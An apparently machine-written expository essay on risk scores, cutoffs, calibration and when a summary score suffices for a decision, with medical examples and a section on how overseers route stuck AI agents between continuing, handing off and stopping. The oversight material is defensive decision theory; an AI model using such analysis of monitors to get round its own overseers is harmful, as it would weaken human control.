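# Risk scores and thresholds: when a single number is not enough to choose the right action

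## Risk scores, thresholds and routing

A risk score is a single number meant to express how likely or how bad an unwanted outcome is. Hospitals score patients, security teams score software flaws, and companies that run AI systems score user requests. They usually then set a threshold and handle cases above it differently from cases below it. This takes little effort, is easy to check, and is enough for many decisions. It is not enough when two cases have the same score but need different actions.

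Two patients come into an emergency department, and the hospital's software correctly gives both the same risk of dying within the month if the staff do nothing more. One is a young woman with a severe infection who would very probably survive with intensive care. The other is an old man in the last stage of a cancer that no treatment will slow, and he has asked to go home. Sending everyone with that score to intensive care would help the woman but take away some of the time the man wanted at home. If nobody with that score were sent, he could go home, but she might die. No cutoff on the score can solve this, because a cutoff can only separate patients whose scores differ.

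### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists describe a choice by its possible outcomes, the available actions, the utilities (a number for how good each action is under each outcome), the evidence about the case, and the probability of each outcome given that evidence. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, illustrates these elements with a patient whose sore throat is either a streptococcal infection or an irritation. The clinician can prescribe an antibiotic at once, or advise rest until the laboratory has cultured a throat sample. The antibiotic makes the illness milder if there is an infection, does nothing for an irritation, and may have side effects either way. The utilities have to reflect all of these effects. The evidence, x, is whatever the clinician can observe about the patient, and the probability is P(y = 1 | x), where y = 1 means that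 the patient is infected. The clinician cannot observe the infection itself when choosing, so this probability is the most that x can reveal about it. Manski notes that a court choosing between a guilty and a not-guilty verdict faces a problem of the same form.

In the best case, a risk score is this probability, so a score of 0.3 for the sore throat means a three-in-ten chance of infection. The threshold is the value at which the prescribed action changes, say 0.2 for the antibiotic. Routing means sending a case to one of several actions, which need not be treatments. For this reason, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in rural Burkina Faso, prefers a broad definition of the decision threshold that includes referral to a higher level of care. A band is a range of scores that all receive the same action or label, as when a clinic marks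 everything under 0.2 "low".

Two common measures of a score's quality are easily confused. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about one in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 1% should go on to have the event (*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, 2026). AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case, one that has the unwanted outcome, scores higher than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as an example, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test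 on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91.

A model can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are useless. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%, and with any sensible cutoff she would get the wrong operation.

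### Where the cutoff comes from

Take two actions, acting on a case or leaving it alone, and an outcome that is either bad or good. Let p be the probability that the case is bad. Acting on a bad case gains B compared with leaving it alone, and acting on a good case costs C. The expected gain from acting is then pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so acting is better when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and hence the cutoff

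p* = C / (B + C).

With B = 9 and C = 1, the cutoff p* is 0.1. At p = 0.2, the expected gain from acting is 1.8 and the expected loss is 0.8, so acting is better by 1. At p = 0.05, the expected gain is 0.45 and the expected loss is 0.95, so acting is worse by 0.5. In general, the advantage of acting is (B + C)(p − p*), so the expected loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the distance between p and the cutoff, and is small for cases near it.

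The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the formula to medicine in two papers, published in 1975 and 1980. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit them with the first derivation they know of, and note that Elkan reached the same threshold for machine learning in 2001. The underlying cost model is older. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, take theirs from a 1922 work by Angstrom, in which acting has an immediate cost and failing to act on a bad case brings a larger loss. The best cutoff for a calibrated score is then the cost divided by the loss. This is the same formula because the loss averted by acting is B + C, the net gain plus the cost of acting.

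In Manski's statement of the threshold, B is the utility of treating an ill patient minus the utility of leaving that patient untreated, and C is the utility of leaving a healthy patient untreated minus the utility of treating them. If both are positive, the cutoff lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the clinician only needs to know which side of the cutoff p falls on.

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so anyone who picks a cutoff also picks a ratio, even if they don't realise it. For ADNEX, used here to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, a common recommendation is a cutoff of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In the test data, 578 women were above the cutoff, 414 of them with a malignant tumour, and 316 were below it, 20 of them with one. Compared with giving every woman advanced surgery, the rule spared 296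 women an unnecessary advanced operation, a gain of 296 in units of C, but missed 20 cancers, a loss of 180. The net gain of 116 is smaller than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

Clinicians from different countries considered cutoffs from 5% to 40% reasonable for the same decision. A 5% cutoff implies that B is 19 times C, while a 40% cutoff implies that B is 1.5 times C. Two surgeons who agree that a woman's risk is 20% could therefore choose different operations for her.

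People who choose a cutoff on statistical grounds also choose a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, usually without considering it. Flores and colleagues show that judging a classifier by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, treats both kinds of error as equally serious, which puts the cutoff at one half. In prostate cancer screening, that would give the harm of a false alarm, which may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, as much weight as the net benefit of catching a cancer that may kill. Others maximise the Youden index, which is the share of bad cases caught plus the share of good cases cleared, minus one. Van Calster and colleagues object that this implicitly sets the cutoff at the prevalence. In the ADNEX data the prevalence was 49%, outside the range that the clinicians considered reasonable.

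### What the derivation assumes

The derivation is short because it assumes only two actions and a single outcome that either happens or does not. Pauker and Kassirer themselves relaxed the first assumption in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where the physician may also order a test. This replaces the single cutoff with two. The physician withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper. The second assumption fails if the sore throat might be a third illness that calls for isolating the patient, because the clinician then has to weigh more than the probability of a streptococcal infection.

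The most harmful assumption in practice is probably that B and C are the same for every case. The mathematics doesn't require this. Dominitz and Manski write the threshold with a subscript x, so that patients with different characteristics can have different cutoffs. They contrast this with the common practice, in clinical guidelines and elsewhere, of using one conventional cutoff for everyone. Their example is an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug for breast cancer when a woman's predicted five-year risk is above 0.0166. By the formula, that cutoff implies that B is about 59 times C. The ratio is unlikely to be 59 for every woman, because women differ in their other illnesses and in how they feel about side effects.

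Dominitz and Manski assume that the choice of care affects only how severe the disease is, not whether it occurs. This assumption fails for drugs that prevent the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, find the same problem wherever doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The analyst then counts the event twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. They propose treating when the risk of the event without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If the harm equals that of one event per 100 patients and the drug prevents half of all events, the cutoff is 2%.

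The formula p* = C/(B + C) also gives that answer if p is the risk without intervention and B is averaged over the patients the drug saves and those it fails to save. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) makes a related correction for treatments that sometimes do not work. But B is then an estimate of how well the treatment works, which can vary between patients with the same baseline risk, as it did for the two in the emergency department.

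Choosing an action by comparing p with a cutoff also assumes that p is correct. Dominitz and Manski show that with a correct prediction model and the right cutoffs, regret (the utility of the best available action minus that of the action taken) falls to zero as the data grow, whatever the utilities are. This is a good argument for scores, because one team can build the model without knowing what it will be used for, and another can set the cutoffs later. Separating the work this way fails when the model is wrong, since a cutoff that suits correct probabilities may be a poor one for flawed ones, and they think that correctness is rarely credible for the models in common use. However, the size of the error is a bad guide to the harm. With a cutoff of 0.1, estimating 0.9 for a patient whose true probability is 0.3 doesn't change the decision, but estimating 0.12 when the true probability is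 0.08 reverses it.

Finally, the derivation assumes that each case can be decided independently and that the only goal is to maximize expected utility. Flores and colleagues distinguish independent decisions from those with a fixed quota, such as intensive-care beds, where admitting one patient means refusing another and the threshold depends on who else is waiting. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) confirms that a single threshold is optimal for a score that estimates the probability when there are no other constraints. But if a fairness law requires the share of bad cases among those who receive a given decision to be equal across groups, a single threshold will generally violate it, even with perfect probabilities.

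### Four faults that people confuse

When a scoring system sends cases to the wrong place, people usually complain that the score is "inaccurate", which can mean at least four things.

1. The score is miscalibrated: its probabilities do not match the frequencies. In the ADNEX test there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities added up to.
2. The score measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one the decision depends on. Imagine a bank that wants to stop fraud but trains its score on customer complaints, so that people who never read their statements look safe.
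3. The score merges cases that need different actions. The woman with the infection and the man with the cancer had the same risk, correctly estimated, and only one of them stood to gain from intensive care.
4. The cutoff discards differences within a band. If a security team marks every alert above 0.1 "review", an alert at 0.95 may wait in the queue behind one at 0.11.

Distinguishing the faults matters in practice because their remedies differ. Miscalibration is often the easiest to repair, because an analyst can rescale the probabilities or move the cutoff. The ADNEX probabilities were too low, and at a ratio of nine to one, the cutoff with the lowest expected loss in that dataset was 6% rather than 10%. Neither repair helps when a score predicts a proxy. The bank needs data on fraud, because its score could be perfectly calibrated for complaints, and a calibration check against complaints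 would then reveal no problem.

Rescaling does not separate merged cases either, since two cases with the same score before the adjustment have the same score after it. Ordinary calibration checks do not detect this fault because they compare averages. Suppose a clinic gives a score of 0.2 to a group in which half the patients have a true probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.35. The score is calibrated, but with a cutoff of 0.1 the clinic treats all of them, including the half it should not have treated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a stricter standard, strong calibration, which requires the probabilities to match the frequencies for every combination of the predictors. They consider it practically unachievable. Even strong calibration would not help with the two patients in the emergency department, because their probabilities were already right and they differed in how much they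 would benefit from treatment. Whether a score is enough for a decision therefore depends on the actions and utilities as well as the probabilities.

The loss within a band is different because the information exists but the routing discards it. This does no harm if there are only two actions and each case is handled on its own. Net benefit, a common measure of a model's clinical usefulness that subtracts weighted false alarms from correct detections, by design does not change when probabilities shift without crossing the cutoff. The loss matters when someone later has to make another choice, such as which alert to open first, and has only the label. Passing on the number with the label usually fixes this.

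## What it means for a score to be enough for a decision

By design, every score discards most of what the decision-maker knows about a case. This does no harm if the decision would have been the same with all the information. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) define exactly when this holds. They study AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task step by step, and ask when an overseer should let an agent continue, hand its task to a stronger system, or stop it. The definition is not specific to AI, so it also applies to risk scores for patients and software flaws.

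### The definition

Write h for everything the decision-maker can observe about a case, and g(h) for a summary of it, which may be a score, a band label or a list of several numbers. For each available action a, let Q_a(h) be the expected utility of taking a in case h, costs included. The best actions for h are those with the highest Q_a(h), and there is more than one if some are tied. The summary g is enough for the decision, or decision-sufficient, if some rule d that sees only g(h) picks a best action with probability one:

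d(g(h)) is a best action for h, for almost every h.

"Almost every" refers to the cases the decision-maker actually meets. A score can therefore be enough in one hospital but not in another that admits a kind of patient the first never sees. It can also stop being enough when a new treatment arrives, because the definition depends on the available actions.

A summary is enough for a decision if all the cases that share it have a best action in common. If two of them don't, any rule that uses only the summary is wrong about at least one. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, defines the same property for prediction problems and works out what happens with ties. Suppose that actions a and b are tied for best in one case and only a is best in another. The two cases can share a summary, because a rule can choose a for both. With three or more cases,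 it is not enough for each pair to have a best action in common. If the best actions are a or b in one case, b or c in another, and a or c in a third, each pair has one in common, but no single action is best for all three.

With only two actions, intervening or leaving the case alone, Zhang and colleagues' definition becomes simpler. Let

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_leave(h)

be the advantage of intervening. Zhang and colleagues prove that g is enough if and only if it preserves the sign of τ, ties aside. It must be possible to divide the values of g into two groups so that one contains every case with τ above zero and the other every case with τ below zero. The size of the advantage doesn't matter. A summary may merge a patient who would gain ten years from an operation with one who would gain a week, but not the one who would gain a week with one who would lose a day.

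For the sore throat, the antibiotic's advantage is (B + C)(p − p*), so its sign depends only on whether p is above or below the cutoff p*. A label with two values is therefore enough to make the decision. In general, the smallest sufficient summary is the name of the best action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, have used this idea since at least 2006. As *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, grouping situations by their best action shrinks the problem as far as possible without losing the best policy.

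With a finite list of actions, a single number that is enough for the decision always exists in principle, because we can number the actions and give each case the number of its best one. In practice, the number people already have is usually the probability of something bad, which may not be enough. Knowing how well a case could turn out may not be enough either. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) proves that a summary can preserve the utility of the best action without preserving which action it is. For example, two patients may have equally good prospects under the best care, even though the best care is surgery for one and drugs for the other.

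### How this differs from Fisher's and Blackwell's notions

Statisticians already had a much more demanding notion of sufficiency. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, used the word for a statistic that keeps all the information in the data about an unknown parameter. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to learn how biased it is. The number of heads is sufficient. If there were seven heads, all 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the bias, so knowing the order is no further help. Fisher's definition does not involve actions or utilities.

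In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), the statistician David Blackwell compared "experiments" by their usefulness for decisions. An experiment here is any source of signals about an unknown state of the world, such as a laboratory test. One experiment ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and utilities.

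Blackwell's theorem links this ranking to garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding random noise to the other, without knowing the true state. For example, suppose a test is right 90% of the time for both infected and healthy patients, and a clerk writes down the opposite result at random one time in ten. The clerk's record is a garbling of the test and is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A doctor who has the original result can imitate the clerk by reversing it at random one time in ten. She can therefore use any strategy that works with the record, so she can't be worse off with the original.

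Conversely, if a signal is not a garbling of another, it is strictly more useful in at least one decision problem, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves for finite sets. Blackwell's order therefore leaves many pairs of signals unranked. For example, one test might catch 99% of infections but give false alarms for 40% of healthy patients, while another catches 60% of infections and gives false alarms for only 1% of healthy patients. Neither is a garbling of the other, and the first is better when a missed infection would be disastrous, while the second is better when unnecessary treatment would be.

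Fisher's and Blackwell's tests are equivalent for a score computed from a patient's record. The score is always a garbling of the record, though one without randomness. It is as useful as the record for every decision only if the record is also a garbling of the score, and *On Experiments* (2025) defines a sufficient statistic by this two-way equivalence. The coin example meets this condition because someone who knows only that there were seven heads can shuffle seven heads and three tails at random, and the result will have the same distribution as the original sequence for any bias.

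A summary can fail both tests and still be enough for one decision. Suppose a clinic's patients each have a probability of infection of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.6, and the clinic prescribes an antibiotic when the probability is above 0.1. A nurse writes "low" for patients at 0.05 and "high" for the rest. The label is not sufficient in Fisher's sense, because the full record still distinguishes "high" patients at 0.6 from those at 0.2. It also fails Blackwell's test, because the record would be more useful than the label if the clinic had to decide whom to isolate and isolation were worthwhile only above 0.5. But the label is as good as the full record for prescribing the antibiotic, because it shows which patients are above 0.1.

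Sevetlidis calculated the effect of using such a label in an artificial population with ten equally common kinds of case, whose probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.95. The label records only whether the probability is above or below one half. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the label is as good as the exact probability for guessing the outcome, and a quarter of the guesses are wrong with either. The label is worse for stating a probability, with the mean squared error rising from about 0.168 to 0.188. Sevetlidis also trained small neural networks on noisy data from this population. When a network had little internal capacity and was trained only to tell whether the probability was above or below one half, a second model could identify the side almost perfectly from the network's internal state. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of the five probability levels on that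 side a case had. Sevetlidis cautions that this failure doesn't prove the information is gone. It is still a good reason not to assume that a summary made for one decision will be enough for another.

Blackwell's standard is right for a laboratory that publishes a test without knowing which decisions doctors will use it for. A team that builds a score for one known decision can accept a much weaker standard, but it has to check the score again if the decision changes.

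### A rule on the score is not always a cutoff

The definition requires some rule based on the summary, but the rule need not be a threshold. For example, suppose that patients need urgent treatment if their body temperature is below 35 °C or above 40 °C, that they can wait if it is in between, and that nothing else matters. Temperature is then enough for the decision, because a rule with two cutoffs is always right. A rule with only one cutoff makes mistakes. If a nurse treats everyone above 40 °C, she misses the patients with hypothermia, and if she lowers the cutoff until it includes them, she treats almost everybody.

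A threshold works only if the cases that need each action lie in separate stretches of the scale, in the order in which the rule assigns the actions. With two actions and one cutoff, all cases with a positive advantage must lie on one side of the cutoff and all cases with a negative advantage on the other. A threshold can therefore perform badly for two reasons. The score may be the same for cases that need different actions, so that no rule based on the score alone can choose correctly for all of them. Or the score may separate these cases, but in an order that a single cutoff can't use, and then a different rule on the same score will solve the problem without more data.

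### How much a score can lose

Decision sufficiency is all or nothing, and few real scores will meet it exactly. If relying on a score puts one patient in ten thousand in the wrong ward, the score fails the definition but may still be good enough to use. Measuring the loss from relying on the score is more informative, and Zhang and colleagues derive such a measure by comparing two decision-makers.

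The first sees the whole case and takes the best action every time. Her average utility is

V_full = E[max_a Q_a].

The second sees only g. For each value of g he has to choose one action for all the cases that share it, so he does best by choosing the one with the highest average utility among them. His average utility is

V_g = E[max_a E(Q_a | g)].

The abstraction loss is the difference:

Gap(g) = E[max_a Q_a] − E[max_a E(Q_a | g)].

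The loss can't be negative. In each case the best action is at least as good as any other action b. If we average over the cases with a given value of g, the mean utility of the best actions is therefore at least the mean utility of any b, including the one the second decision-maker picks. The loss is zero exactly when the action he picks is also a best action in almost every individual case, which is again the definition of decision sufficiency. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information*, a 2011 work on computer vision, already used this version of the idea. It calls a statistic sufficient for a task if the lowest achievable expected loss is the same with the statistic as with the full data.

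The abstraction loss remains even when there is no estimation error. Both expectations in the formula are the true ones, so the second decision-maker already knows exactly how well each action works on average at every score. More data or a better algorithm can bring a real system that uses the score closer to V_g, but the system can't exceed V_g without another fact about the case.

For problems with two actions and an outcome that either happens or doesn't, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides the regret of a scoring rule into two parts. One comes from miscalibration. The other, the grouping regret, comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities, and it is the abstraction loss for this simpler problem. In the earlier example, the clinic gave a score of 0.2 to a group in which half the patients had a true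 probability of 0.05 and half 0.35. With B = 9 and C = 1, treating the whole group is worth 1 per patient compared with treating nobody, and treating only the half at 0.35 is worth 1.25 per patient in the group, so the grouping regret is 0.25 per patient.

An analyst who doesn't know the individual probabilities may still be able to estimate their variance v within the group. If m is the distance between the group's average probability and the cutoff, the grouping regret is at most

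½(B + C)(√(v + m²) − m).

The spread of probabilities within a score limits the loss but does not determine it. In the clinic, v is 0.0225 and m is 0.1, so the loss could be at most about 0.40, but it could also be zero. If nine in every 13 patients had a probability of 0.1 and the other four had 0.425, the average and variance would be the same, but treating everyone would be right, since the two actions are equally good at 0.1.

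The limit is highest when the group's average probability is at the cutoff. The earlier result that mistakes near the cutoff do little harm applies to single cases whose own probability is near it. A group can average 0.1 while its members are far from 0.1 on both sides, and mistakes about those members do much more harm.

### A lower bound from conflicting cases

Zhang and colleagues also give a minimum for the loss, which applies to any finite number of actions. Suppose that in some cases action a is better than every other action by at least γ, and that in others b is better than every other action by at least γ. At a given value of g, let q_a and q_b be the shares of these two kinds of case. If the rule chooses a at this value, it loses at least γ on the share q_b. If it chooses b, it loses at least γ on the share q_a, and with any third action it loses on both. Whatever it does, the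 loss at this value is at least γ times the smaller share. Averaging over all values of g gives

Gap(g) ≥ γ E[min(q_a, q_b)].

To use the bound, an analyst needs only a margin and the shares of conflicting cases, not the exact utility of every action. Conflicting cases must have exactly the same value of g. Two patients with scores of 0.31 and 0.34 don't count as a conflict if the rule uses the scores, but they do if it uses only a band label that covers both.

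### A worked example

A company has an AI agent that sometimes gets stuck. An overseer can let it continue, hand the task to a stronger system, or stop. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and a handoff subtracts 0.2 from the result whether it works or not. The overseer's failure score correctly gives every case a 0.8 chance of failing if the agent continues. The stronger system would succeed with probability 0.9 in half of the cases, but only 0.2 in the other half, where the agent has already done something hard to undo.

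Continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in every case. A handoff is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the first half and 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.8 in the second.

| Cases | Continue | Hand off | Stop | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable half | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | Hand off |
| Other half | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | Stop |
| Average of both | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | Stop |

An overseer who can tell the two halves apart hands off in the first and stops in the second. These choices are worth 0.6 and 0, or 0.3 on average. An overseer who sees only the score has to treat all the cases alike, and the best single action is to stop, which is worth 0. Choosing at random doesn't help, because any mixture of the three actions is worth at most 0. The abstraction loss is therefore 0.3 per case, and the overseer who sees only the score gains nothing from having a stronger system available.

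The lower bound is also 0.3. In the first half of the cases, handing off is better than stopping by 0.6 and better than continuing by 1.2. In the second half, stopping is better than continuing by 0.6 and better than handing off by 0.8. The margin γ is the smallest of these differences, 0.6, and each share is one half, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The loss can also be larger than the bound. If 90% of the cases were recoverable, the overseer with the score would hand off every time and average 0.46, while the informed overseer would average 0.54. The loss would be 0.08 and the bound would be 0.06.

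The loss also depends on which actions are available. Without the option to stop, the best choice is to hand off in the first half and continue in the second, for an average of 0. The overseer with only the score would hand off every time and average −0.1, so the loss falls to 0.1. If handing off also carried no penalty, its value in the second half would be −0.6, the same as continuing. Handing off would then be a best action in every case, so the same failure score would be enough.

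All the cases really do have the same probability of failure, so the problem is neither miscalibration nor grouping in Perez-Lebel and colleagues' sense. If the unknown is whether the agent will fail when left alone, the score also passes Fisher's and Blackwell's tests, because nothing else in the record bears on that. Blackwell's guarantee covers every decision whose utilities depend only on the action and this unknown, but the overseer's decision also depends on whether the stronger system would succeed. A score for the stronger system's success, 0.9 or 0.2, would also be a single number, and it would be enough here.

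Real cases are never divided this neatly, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with agents. Many tasks with a high failure score were worth handing over, and about as many were worth abandoning.

### What recalibration can and cannot change

The usual response to a score that routes badly is to recalibrate it, which means replacing each score s with a corrected value T(s). Most corrections are meant to keep the order of the cases, so suppose that T is strictly increasing. If s is above t, then T(s) is above T(t). If s is at or below t, then T(s) is at or below T(t). So

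T(s) > T(t) exactly when s > t.

A rule that acts above t on the old scale therefore acts on the same cases as a rule that acts above T(t) on the new one. If T is continuous, every threshold rule on the new scale also matches one on the old scale. Every cutoff within the range of the new scores is T(t) for some t, and a cutoff outside that range means acting on everyone or on no one, which the old score also allowed. The two scores then offer the same threshold policies, so the best of these policies has the same value with either score. With several cutoffs and a fixed order of actions, the same argument applies to each cutoff.

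The abstraction loss doesn't change either. Since T can be reversed, any rule on the new score, threshold or not, is also a rule on the old one.

Recalibration can still improve a rule that applies the cutoff p* directly to the score, because p* is the right cutoff only for true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the score can do better than recalibrating it and then applying p*. Moving the cutoff on the uncorrected score works equally well if the true frequency of bad outcomes never falls as the score rises. Using a 6% cutoff for ADNEX instead of 10% was this second kind of correction.

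The result doesn't cover corrections that change the order of the scores. For example, the chance of needing urgent treatment is high at very low and very high body temperatures and low in between. If an analyst converts each temperature into that chance, 33 °C and 41 °C both get high scores, and a single cutoff can identify the urgent cases. But if the first patient needs warming and the second needs cooling, the calibrated risk isn't enough to choose the treatment, although the temperature was. Isotonic regression, a common method that fits a curve that never falls but may have flat stretches, can cause a milder version of this problem. Cases on a flat stretch get the same score even if their original scores differed.

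How much recalibration helps depends on which part of the regret is larger. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate speech detection, with six existing language classifiers, 14 datasets and cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.99. Standard measures of calibration error were poor predictors of how much recalibration would improve a classifier's decisions, because a badly calibrated score can still be on the right side of the cutoff. Their estimate of the regret due to miscalibration predicted the improvement from isotonic regression well, with a squared correlation of 0.88. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Larger gains came from retraining the classifier's last layer or fitting a second model to the text and the score together, which both use information that the score alone doesn't contain. These methods needed more computing time, and one form of the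 second model took about ten million times as long to fit as isotonic regression.

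## When one number is enough, and when more are needed

For many decisions, a single probability is enough. If the outcome is either bad or good, and the utility of an action depends only on the action and the outcome, then the probability p that the case is bad, given all the evidence about it, is enough to choose among any number of actions.

The reason is that each action's expected utility is a straight line in p:

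EU(a) = p · u(a, bad) + (1 − p) · u(a, good).

The two utilities are fixed numbers, so a given action has the same expected utility in all cases with the same p, and those cases therefore have the same best action. Other information in the record matters only if it changes p.

The condition on the utilities is easy to overlook. It did not hold for the two patients in the emergency department, because the utility of intensive care depended on the patient as well as the outcome.

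### Three actions and two cutoffs

A company that screens requests to an AI system can ignore a request, ask a person to review it, or block it. Suppose these are the utilities:

| If the request is | Ignore | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −10 | −2 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |

The expected utilities are

- ignore: −10p
- review: −0.5 − 1.5p
- block: −3 + 3p

Ignoring and reviewing are equally good when −10p = −0.5 − 1.5p, which gives p = 0.5/8.5, or about 0.059. Reviewing and blocking are equally good when −0.5 − 1.5p = −3 + 3p, which gives p = 2.5/4.5, or about 0.556. The company should ignore requests with p below 0.059, review those between 0.059 and 0.556, and block those above 0.556.

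At a risk score of about 0.231, ignoring and blocking a request are equally good, but reviewing it is better than either, so 0.231 isn't a cutoff while the company can review requests. If the loss from reviewing a harmless request were more than 2.4 instead of 0.5, reviewing would never be the best action, and 0.231 would be the only cutoff.

Cutoffs always work for problems of this kind. On a graph of expected utility against p, each action is a straight line, and the best action at any p is the one whose line is highest. As p rises, a line can overtake the highest one only if it has a greater slope. Once a line falls below another, it stays below, so its action is never best again. This means k actions need at most k − 1 cutoffs.

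The same probability also serves decisions with different utilities. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an infectious disease. A doctor who knows the probability that someone is infected can use it to decide whether to let them go for a stroll and whether to let them work in a nursing home, changing only the cutoff because the risks differ. She can also use it to decide on a treatment invented after the model was built.

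### Calibration and refinement

All of this requires the probability given all the evidence, but a calibrated score may reflect much less of that evidence. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful and the company's score is 0.1 for every request. The score is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. The company reviews every request, and the average utility is −0.65.

Suppose another calibrated score assigns 0.01 to 80% of the requests, hands 15% a score of 0.3 and gives the remaining 5% a score of 0.94. The company ignores the lowest group, reviews the middle one and blocks the highest, and the average utility rises to about −0.23. Both scores would pass the same calibration check, which is why Gopalan and colleagues call calibration on its own a very weak property.

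In *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (1983), Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg called the missing quality "refinement". One calibrated score is at least as refined as another if the second is a garbling of the first in Blackwell's sense, meaning that the second can be produced from the first, possibly with added randomness, without looking at the request again. The constant score of 0.1 is the least refined calibrated score for these requests, because anyone can produce it without looking at the request. The most refined score gives 1 to every harmful request and 0 to every harmless one.

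By Blackwell's theorem, a more refined score is at least as good for every decision about a yes-or-no outcome. It is better only if it separates cases that fall on different sides of a cutoff. Splitting a group of requests scored 0.1 into halves scored 0.08 and 0.12 would not help here, because the company would review both halves.

Systems with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in refinement. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and clinicians could take over some of the cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, probably because Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its wrong verdicts from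 its right ones.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Many scores are not probabilities. A triage score may be a sum of points, and a laboratory result is a concentration. If the probability of a bad outcome never falls as the score rises, a cutoff works as well as any other rule based on that score alone.

The usual condition for this is a monotone likelihood ratio. Let f₁(s) be how common the score s is among bad cases and f₀(s) how common it is among good ones. The condition is that f₁(s)/f₀(s) never falls as s rises. By Bayes' rule,

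odds of a bad outcome given s = odds before seeing s × f₁(s)/f₀(s),

so the probability of a bad outcome never falls either, and each cutoff on the probability corresponds to a cutoff on the score.

The condition can fail for ordinary-looking scores. Suppose the scores of good cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of bad cases follow a bell curve centred on 1. If the standard deviation for bad cases is also 1, the ratio rises steadily with the score. But if it is 2, the ratio falls until the score reaches about −0.33, then rises. In that case, a score of −3 is about six times as common among bad cases as among good ones, while a score of 2 is only about three times as common. Anyone who acts only on high scores will miss the bad cases at the bottom of the scale.

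Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, extended the result to outcomes with more than two values, such as the severity θ of an infection. The likelihood-ratio condition must then hold for every pair of severities. They also required the utilities to be monotone, which with two actions means that acting is worse than waiting when θ is below some severity θ₀ and better when θ is above it. They proved that for any rule that uses the score, some threshold rule does at least as well at every severity. The doctor can therefore confine herself to threshold rules without knowing how common each severity is, although she needs to know this to find the best cutoff.

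A short argument shows why acting remains right once it has become right. Let D(θ) be the advantage of acting at severity θ, and compare a score s with a higher score s′. Moving from s to s′ multiplies the weight of each severity by

r(θ) = f(s′ | θ) / f(s | θ),

which never falls as θ rises. The factor on every positive value of D is at least r(θ₀), and the factor on every negative value is at most r(θ₀). If the average advantage of acting was positive at s, it therefore can't be negative at s′.

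The theorem only compares rules on the same score. It offers no protection if the score merges patients who need different treatment.

### Single crossing

A threshold works if the likelihood ratio and the utilities are both monotone, but a more general condition, single crossing, is enough. Let b(s) be the average advantage of acting among cases with score s. If b changes sign at most once as s rises, from negative to positive, then acting above a cutoff is as good as any other rule based on the score. The advantage can still rise and fall many times within that limit.

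Difficulty scores often fail this condition. In *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade*, de Pastor (2026) studied a cascade, a system that runs a smaller model first and then decides whether to run a larger one. Both models predict the results of a simulated robot's actions. The larger model can have a lower average error and still lead to a worse choice of action in some situations, so the difficulty of a task is not the same as the benefit of using the larger model for it.

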